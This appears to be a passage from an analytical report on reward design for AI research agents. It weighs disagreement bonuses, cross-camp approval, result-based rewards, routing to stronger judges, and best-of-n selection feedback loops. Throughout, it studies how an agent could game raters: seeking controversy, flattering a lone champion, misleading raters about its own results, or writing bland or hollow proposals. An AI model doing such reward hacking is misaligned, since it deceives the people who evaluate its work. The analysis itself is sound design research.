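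In training, the developer could give each of ten raters one vote per hundred proposals and add a bonus to a proposal's reward for each vote it receives. A rater who is swayed by a certain flourish could then reward it only once per round, and if every proposal contained it, it would give none of them an advantage. The agent would still benefit from writing whatever excites that rater most, so competition for the vote could push it towards ever stronger flourishes. The reward would also be sparse. If the ten votes went to ten different proposals, about two in five randomly chosen groups of eight would contain no proposal with a vote.

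The case for such votes depends on whether a lone supporter knows something that isn't reflected in the panel's average. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked the papers in several ways to choose which ones a conference should have rescued if it could accept 10 percent more, then compared how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years.

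Choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did about as well as a lottery. Choosing papers with the highest average score did better, by 7.75 percentile points of citations. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where one paper in each pair had at least one score good enough for acceptance. The difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points (interval −2.6 to 2.8).

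The highest single score beat the lottery by 5.6 points before any adjustment, but the advantage disappeared after Wang adjusted for the average. A high top score was mostly a sign that the whole panel liked the paper, so the result gives little support to the champion maximum. An agent trained on the champion maximum would have an incentive to win over one rater without improving the average, which would make the top score a worse sign of the panel's opinion.

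Ranking by variance did 3 points better than looking for a lone supporter, but 4.7 points worse than ranking by the average and not clearly better than the lottery. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether disagreement helps identify neglected work, and it is discouraging. It isn't decisive, because Wang measured average citations, while golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. A reviewer with only one vote may also use knowledge that isn't reflected in their score. In addition, Wang could trace citations for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers.

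Finally, the developer could give more weight to raters with a good record, but rewarding raters for matching the eventual consensus can discourage those who hold minority views. In September 2022, Community Notes began to tie users' right to write notes to how well their ratings agreed with final outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters who leaned towards the minority view fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. X loosened its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

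Their model of the behaviour assumes that raters report a weighted average of their own opinion and the consensus they expect. If the four enthusiasts in panel D expected a consensus of 5 and gave it the same weight as their own opinion, their 9s would become 7s. The variance would fall from 3.84 to 0.96, removing most of the disagreement that the reward was meant to detect.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's leniency and the rater's viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the predictions. A rater who always disagrees with the majority in the same way keeps full influence. On Community Notes data, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent.

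Weighting each rater in panel C by the inverse of their prediction-error variance lowers the average from 3.6 to 3.2 if the champion's variance is three times that of each other rater, and raises it to 4.5 if the champion's variance is a third of theirs. The method therefore gives less weight to an erratic enthusiast and can give more to a consistent dissenter, but a rater who predictably loves one school's work also counts as consistent.

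*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tries to measure whether a rater responds to quality at all, after accounting for ideology. Under this method, an expert who spots a flaw that others miss gains weight if later ratings agree with the expert's. In research, that agreement may take years, and until then the expert could look like someone who can't recognise quality.

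### Paying for results

Raters' records and the agent's reward would both be more trustworthy if they depended on what happened in the world. One design rewards the agent when a dispute leads to a test that settles it. Before the experiment and again after seeing its result, each rater states the probability that the proposal's main claim is true. The reward is the decrease in the variance of the raters' answers.

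Suppose half the panel starts at 80 percent and the other half at 20, a variance of 900 in squared percentage points. A good experiment moves the two halves to 85 and 65, which lowers the variance to 100 and gives a reward of 800. The provocative proposal might start with the same split over whether behavioural testing is worthless, but one game can't settle that, so the raters don't move and the reward is zero. This reward resembles curiosity rewards for learning progress, and the agent gains nothing by repeatedly provoking the same permanent dispute.

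The agent could still look for disputes that are easy to settle but unimportant. Raters might disagree strongly about the accuracy of an obscure model on an obscure dataset, then agree as soon as they see the number. The reward therefore needs a separate judgement of importance, which makes it depend on opinion again. An agent that reports its own results could also get raters to agree by misleading them, so somebody else would have to repeat at least some of the experiments.

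A second design rewards the agent when a minority view turns out to be right. Suppose the panel's average forecast gives an experiment a 30 percent chance of success, while its champion says 80 percent. The developer scores each forecast by its squared error and sets the agent's reward to the panel's error minus the champion's. If the experiment succeeds, the agent gains 0.49 − 0.04, or 0.45. If it fails, the agent loses 0.55.

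When the champion is right about the odds, the agent gains 0.25 on average. When the panel is right, it loses 0.25, so the agent doesn't benefit from finding a gullible champion. This depends on the penalty. If the developer rewarded the agent for vindicated champions but didn't penalize it for mistaken ones, the agent would gain 0.135 on average even when the panel was right, and it could earn that reward by proposing long shots.

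*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* shows that part of this is already practical. Its system runs the experiments that an idea generator proposes and uses the results as the reward. This works when an experiment is quick and has a clear measure of success. Like the benchmarks for known alignment failures, this reward covers the questions on which a panel's opinion matters least.

Elsewhere, the delay between policy updates would be too long. Wang had to wait two years for citations, which are a poor substitute for correctness, and about three in ten papers left no traceable record. The developer could train a model to predict outcomes and use its predictions as the reward, but the agent could then learn to exploit the predictor.

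If unresolved questions earn nothing, the agent can also learn to avoid important questions that rarely resolve. Suppose a minor question always resolves and earns 0.1, while an important one earns 0.25 but resolves only 30 percent of the time. The important question is then worth 0.075 on average, so the agent learns to avoid it. A fixed reward for unresolved questions would correct this, but it would also reward the agent for asking things that nobody can check. Researchers cannot safely run an experiment to settle the most important question in alignment, which is whether a powerful model would act against its users.

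### Rewarding approval across camps

The opposite approach rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the model behind Community Notes, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line, which the model learns from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain is i_n, and X publishes a note only if i_n is high enough. The fitting procedure penalises a large i_n more heavily than a large f_n, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

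A simple version for a research panel would set the reward to the lower of two camps' average scores. If the enthusiasts in each panel form one camp and the others form the second, A earns 7, B earns 1, C earns 3 and D earns 5. Provocation and appeals to one school earn little, because the reward depends on the camp that likes the proposal less. The contested proposal also earns less than the safe one. If its enthusiasts were spread across both camps, with two 9s and three 5s in each, it would earn 6.6, the same as its mean, so the rule penalises disagreement only when the camps' averages differ.

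In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training language models on this kind of reward. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the policy would learn from the predicted cross-camp score. They warn that a policy trained only on that score would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. It might also learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. To counter blandness, they suggest an extra reward for notes that try a new style or framing, but this would bring back some of the risks of rewarding novelty.

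AI-written notes on X show a cautious-looking pattern. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1 percent of a language model's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0 percent of human notes, but about 1.1 percent reached "not helpful" status, compared with 4.1 percent of human notes. Either inoffensive writing or choosing easier posts could produce this pattern.

The most serious problem for research is that a single line can't represent every kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, using two lines instead of one. The first matched left and right in politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Adding the second line improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added little.

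They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Left and right often agreed about these notes, and the remaining split was between people who trust institutions and people who don't.

The gap doesn't prove that X suppressed good notes. The divisive notes also had lower general helpfulness in the two-line model, so the current rule would have rejected them either way, and some may have been worse. But the single-line model doesn't show that a distinct group of raters supported them. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish such notes. X could make its rule stricter by requiring agreement on both lines, or looser by accepting agreement on either.

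A developer using a research panel would face the same choice with less data. They might define the camps as researchers who favour interpretability and researchers who favour behavioural testing. A proposal could win over both camps and still divide theorists from experimenters, but its reward would show only that it was moderately good.

Agreement between camps can also be short-lived. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once a note became visible, people who usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings, while those who usually agreed gave it more support. A small private panel might likewise approve a proposal that the wider field would later split over, and the agent would already have been rewarded.

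There is some evidence that content with cross-camp appeal benefits its readers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feed or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it on Facebook and Reddit, and participants reported slightly worse experiences.

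The alternative feed closest to cross-camp approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Its effect on hostility was in the same direction but not statistically significant on its own, and it reduced the time participants spent on X. None of the five feeds significantly improved participants' knowledge of the news. The experiment tested feeds of existing posts and measured attitudes, so it provides little evidence about whether a policy trained on cross-camp approval would write better research proposals.

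Such a reward would probably penalize unpopular but sound research most. If the deception experiment threatened a method that one camp's work relied on, that camp might score it low despite an excellent design, and the proposal would receive a lower reward than one that threatened neither camp. A proposal to expose a mistake that both camps shared would do even worse, although averaging has that problem too.

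Some loss of information about contested work may be acceptable. In Benkert and Schmutzler's model of consumer ratings, a very strict standard for giving a "like" conveys only what everyone agrees on. When tastes are evenly balanced, this strict standard is one of the best for consumers as a group, because different tastes cancel out. When most people lean the same way, a moderate standard that reveals their taste can be better. Consumers want products that suit them, though, so these results may not apply to a research funder who wants the one disputed project that turns out to be right.

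A developer could reduce the harm by asking raters in both camps whether a proposed experiment is a fair test and whether either result would change their minds, rather than whether they like the proposal. A critic who expects the probe to fail could still give the test a 9. However, people may be reluctant to call a test of their own method fair, and no study cited here has used these ratings as a training reward.

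### The designs compared

The designs fail in different ways, so combining them is better than picking one. A capped bonus, based on a rotating panel's ratings of clarified, neutrally worded proposals, would block most of the routes to controversy-seeking, though it would also moderately discourage contested work. The main remaining problem would be proposals whose substance provokes lasting disputes that their experiments can't settle. Only the rewards based on results address that problem directly.

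| Design | What it limits | What it leaves open | Cost to good contested work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight or cap | Total gain from any split | Small gains from every route | Low; strongly disputed ideas get little help |
| Floor on the mean | Splits with a low average | Dissent above the floor; lucky panels | Some proposals fail by chance |
| Floor on the median | Little; B and D look the same | Even splits | Depends on the floor |
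| Limit on very low scores | Provocation that angers many raters | Appeals to one school that bore the rest | Three hostile raters can veto |
| Third-highest score | Lone champions | Schools with three or more members on the panel | Ideas that only one or two raters understand |
| Neutral rewriting | Provocative wording | Vagueness; appeals through content | Bold claims may become timid |
| Disagreement left after clarification | Ambiguity and rater noise | Provocation that raters understand | Low, but needs several readings |
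| Random assignment and rotation | Flattery of particular raters | Large schools of thought | Fewer specialists on each panel |
| Limited champion votes | Repeated rewards from one rater | Stronger appeals for the same vote | Most contested proposals get no vote |
| Weights from consensus | Erratic raters | Flattery of the majority | High; dissenters learn to conform |
| Weights from consistency | Erratic raters | Predictable partisans | Low for steady dissenters |
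| Payment for settled disputes | Permanent controversy | Trivial disputes; misleading reports | Slow questions earn little |
| Payment for vindicated minorities | Gullible champions, if losses count | Exploiting predicted outcomes | Unresolved questions earn nothing |
| Approval across camps | Provocation and one-school appeals | Blandness; errors that both camps share | High when disagreement follows the camps |

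## Is disagreement better used outside the training reward?

A developer can train an agent on other signals, such as the mean score, and use disagreement only to decide what happens to a finished proposal. This is probably safer, because disagreement then has no direct effect on what the policy learns. Some pressure towards controversy remains, because picking the most disputed proposals from a batch is a mild form of optimisation, and those proposals may later become training data. A policy that is not rewarded for contested work may also stop producing it.

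In the deception-probe example, the provocative version earned 1.49 points more than the plain one under the variance bonus, but it earns 0.4 points less when the reward is the mean rating alone. Under the same idealised training formula, a provocative style that starts at one proposal in 50 falls to about one in 140 after 26 updates, whereas the variance bonus would have made it as common as the plain style by then. The panel may still split over such a proposal, and the laboratory may fund it, without any effect on the policy.

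### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Several recent systems use disagreement to decide which cases need another judgment. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case independently, and the cases they disagree on go to GPT-6 Astra. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a committee of small programs votes on which of two answers is better, and the system calls a language model when the votes conflict.

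Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge works better than sending random ones. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to compare pairs of answers and estimate how unfamiliar each pair was. They sent the most unfamiliar pairs to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On the RewardBench test, sending 9.2 percent of pairs this way raised accuracy from 87.3 to 89.2 percent, while sending the same number at random raised it to 87.5 percent.

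Xu and colleagues also used the verdicts to train a policy. Theirs was a middle course, because uncertainty determined which judge scored an answer but added nothing to the reward. With about 9 percent of comparisons sent to the stronger judge, the trained policy won 28.9 percent of its contests on a standard benchmark, a small gain over 27.7 percent with random routing and 28.1 percent with no routing. A policy could also exploit this arrangement if the stronger judge were more generous than the usual one, because answers that made the usual judge uncertain would then receive higher rewards.

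Routing can also save money. JEV is a cheap judge that returns a verdict and its probability, with no written reasoning. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, accepted its confident verdicts on 1,610 pairs of answers and sent the other 31 percent to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41 percent of the cost. But the first judge has to be good. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a system that started with a weaker judge had to send on 80 percent of cases in one benchmark to come within a point of Claude Opus, compared with 10 percent when JEV judged first.

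The results are worst on the material closest to research proposals. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On free prose with no reference answer, every language model that Li and colleagues tested performed near chance but was still confident. A well-written but hollow proposal might therefore never reach the stronger judge.

A model's stated confidence is no substitute for disagreement. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of weighted dice from short descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 0.4 when it said only that the die was weighted. The predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

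Lail argues that a judge's ignorance and real disagreement among experts call for different responses, because more labels reduce only the first. Using 3,113 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people, Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Ranking by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, and ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the advantage of estimating ignorance over this much simpler rule is unproven. The distinction still matters for research, because a stronger judge can help when raters have misunderstood a proposal, but when informed experts differ about what an experiment will show, they would learn more from running a small version of it than from another opinion.

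### From 100 proposals to 20 projects

Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, ten raters score each one, and the laboratory can afford 20 full projects.

1. The training system receives each proposal's mean score. The full score profiles go only to the people who choose projects.
2. The 15 proposals with the highest means get places. The laboratory reserves the other five places for disputed work.
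3. Among the remaining 85 proposals, the 20 with the widest spread of scores get a second look. The agent answers a fixed set of questions, and new raters score the clarified text. Eight proposals no longer divide the raters, which leaves 12.
4. The raters forecast the result of a small pilot experiment for each of the 12. For seven, enthusiasts and critics make different forecasts, and the laboratory runs the pilots. For two, both sides expect the same result and can't say what they would do differently after seeing it, so the laboratory drops them. The last three have no cheap pilot.
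5. Three of the seven pilots turn out as the enthusiasts expected, and those proposals get places. A lottery among the three proposals without a pilot fills the last two.
6. The laboratory also gives a second look to five proposals chosen at random from those that did not divide the panel.

At half an hour per reading, the first round takes 500 hours and the second looks add 125. If a pilot takes a fiftieth of the resources of a full project, all seven pilots take about a seventh. The vague version of the probe experiment would probably drop out at step 3. The provocative version could reach step 4, but it would then need raters who expected different results.

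The five places should be firmly reserved, because people with discretion tend to pass over disputed projects. The scientists Carson and colleagues studied cut high-variance projects when money was short, but did not add noticeably more when the budget grew.

### Selection is also optimisation

Choosing the most disputed of n proposals is best-of-n selection with disagreement in place of the reward. Selection doesn't change the policy, but the kept outputs follow a different distribution from the policy's usual outputs. Researchers measure this difference by KL divergence. They divide each kept output's probability under selection by its probability under the policy, then average the logarithms of these ratios.

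To calculate it, rank all possible outputs from worst to best by a number u between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. The bound is very close to the true value when the policy is unlikely to write the same text twice, as with long proposals.

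Suppose one draft in 50 is provocative and always divides raters more than the others do. Even without training, the most disputed draft will be provocative 28 percent of the time in a batch of 16 and 87 percent of the time in a batch of 100. The example procedure is less exposed to this effect because it fills five places from the batch, and two provocative drafts can take at most two of them.

Selection also favours proposals that scored high by chance. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If 100 proposals all divided experts equally and a ten-person panel scored each one, the proposal with the widest spread of scores would show about two and a half times its true variance. New raters therefore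 score the proposals in step 3.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it may improve up to some value of n and decline beyond it. Yu and colleagues saw such a decline in mathematics accuracy with 512 candidates, without training the policy.

One remedy is to select less sharply. Taking the five proposals with the widest spreads out of 100 puts each selected proposal about 2.6 nats from the original policy, while drawing five at random from the top 20 reduces that to about 1.4. Even the sharper rule is mild compared with training. Coste and colleagues selected from at most 12,500 answers, and the best of that many is only about 8.4 nats from the original policy. Some of their training runs went beyond 150 nats, although they calculated the distance for training differently.

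### When selected proposals return as training data

The separation between selection and training is easy to lose, and developers sometimes remove it on purpose because generating many outputs for every request takes a lot of compute. *BOND* (2024) trains a policy to produce directly what best-of-n selection would have chosen. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does something similar for a voice assistant, where generating several complete replies before speaking would take too long.

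Selection can also train a model by accident. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of AI-generated images. The image generator offered users four pictures at a time, and the dataset kept only the ones that users chose to enlarge. A model trained on such data learns the users' taste without receiving a reward. A laboratory that fine-tuned its next research agent on funded proposals would likewise teach it the rule used to select them.

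Ferbach and colleagues proved that when users choose from a very large pool and the model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to ordinary reward training with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Ten rounds therefore act like training with a weight of 0.1, and the outputs gradually lose their variety. If the laboratory in the example of provocative drafts kept the most disputed of every 16 drafts and retrained only on those, the provocative share would rise from 2 percent to 28 percent after one round and 99 percent after two.

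A reserved share slows this down. If five of the 20 funded places are reserved for disputed proposals, provocative proposals that succeed only there can make up at most a quarter of the new training data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a loop that alternates at random between two selection rules. If the rules favour clearly different outputs, the model settles on a mixture of the two kinds. When one rule is used a quarter of the time, and each rule boosts the other's favourites at most a tenth as much as its own, that rule's favourites end up as 17 to 28 percent of the output.

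This result applies equally to good and bad disputed work, so a reserved share could preserve provocation as well as worthwhile proposals through many rounds of retraining. The laboratory can weaken that effect by labelling proposals from the reserved places and leaving them out of training until their results are in.

### Will there be anything contested left to select?

The best argument for keeping disagreement in the reward is that selection is limited to what the policy writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a general version of this limit, showing that the best achievable result depends on how well the original policy covers good responses.

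Training on the mean could reduce that coverage. The contested panel D averaged 6.6 and the safe panel A averaged 7. If one proposal in ten starts out like D and the rest like A, the idealised formula reduces the contested share to 0.2 percent after 100 updates. Fewer than one in five batches of 100 would then contain a contested proposal, so the reserved places would usually go to other proposals that had divided the raters.

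A strong enough KL penalty prevents most of this loss. With a weight of 1, the contested share would settle at about 7 percent, but with a weight of 0.1 it would still end up at 0.2 percent. The idea generators described earlier were trained without a KL penalty. The laboratory could also draw some proposals from an earlier version of the policy, although these would lack any skill the agent had gained since.

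Disagreement may survive training on the mean, as it did among Coste and colleagues' reward models, but disagreement over answers that some raters overrate is not very reassuring. The number of proposals that still divide raters after clarification, which was 12 in the example, needs monitoring. If that number fell to one or two over several batches, there would be a case for adding a small, capped bonus to the reward. Starting with the bonus would risk controversy-seeking before it was known whether the policy needed any encouragement.

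### Is averaging any safer?

Experts may recognise provocation, which would make controversy-seeking less of a concern. If most of a panel marked down an overblown claim whichever side it favoured, the scores would be low and close together, and a variance bonus would be small. This is plausible for human experts reading carefully, and no experiment on research agents contradicts it. It is less convincing for a champion maximum, which needs only one high score, or for reward models, given how language-model judges performed on elaborate prose. Training would also keep reinforcing any provocation the raters failed to recognise.

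Another reply is that a modest bonus leaves the proposals with the broadest support on top. The arithmetic bears this out, but broad support can be gamed as well. Consider a fifth version of the probe experiment:

- **Bland:** "We evaluate several established probes on several established deception datasets and discuss their strengths and limitations."

Suppose all ten raters give a 7 to a proposal that includes every school of thought's favourite method, is certainly feasible, and could not produce a result that would embarrass anyone.

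| Version | Mean | Standard-deviation bonus (0.3) | Variance bonus (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 6.19 | 6.08 |
| Provocative | 5.6 | 6.54 | 7.57 |
| Bland | 7.0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The mean and the modest bonus both rank the bland version first, and the larger bonus ranks the provocative one first. None of them favours the plain version, which is the only one with a definite question and the possibility of a disappointing answer.

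An agent rewarded for the average of raters' scores learns to be bland, because any sentence that annoys a rater lowers the reward, even if the sentence is right. Expert panels may make this worse. Carson and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers were harsher on proposals in their own field and put feasibility ahead of innovation. An agent trained on such scores would learn to avoid failure by proposing work that makes no claims.

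This weakens the case against rewarding disagreement, since the usual alternative can also be hacked. It also reveals a gap in the procedure for 100 proposals, which trains on the mean and inspects mainly the proposals that divide raters. A provocative proposal is likely to be inspected because it splits the panel, whereas a bland one goes straight to one of the first 15 places. Agreement between judges doesn't protect against this either. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which three other low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

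Step 6 includes random second looks for this reason. If one in ten of the undisputed proposals were hollow, five checks would find at least one hollow proposal in 41 percent of batches, and fifty checks over ten batches would almost certainly find some. The raters have already agreed that these proposals are good, so they would need a different question for these checks, such as what result would change what anyone in the field does next.
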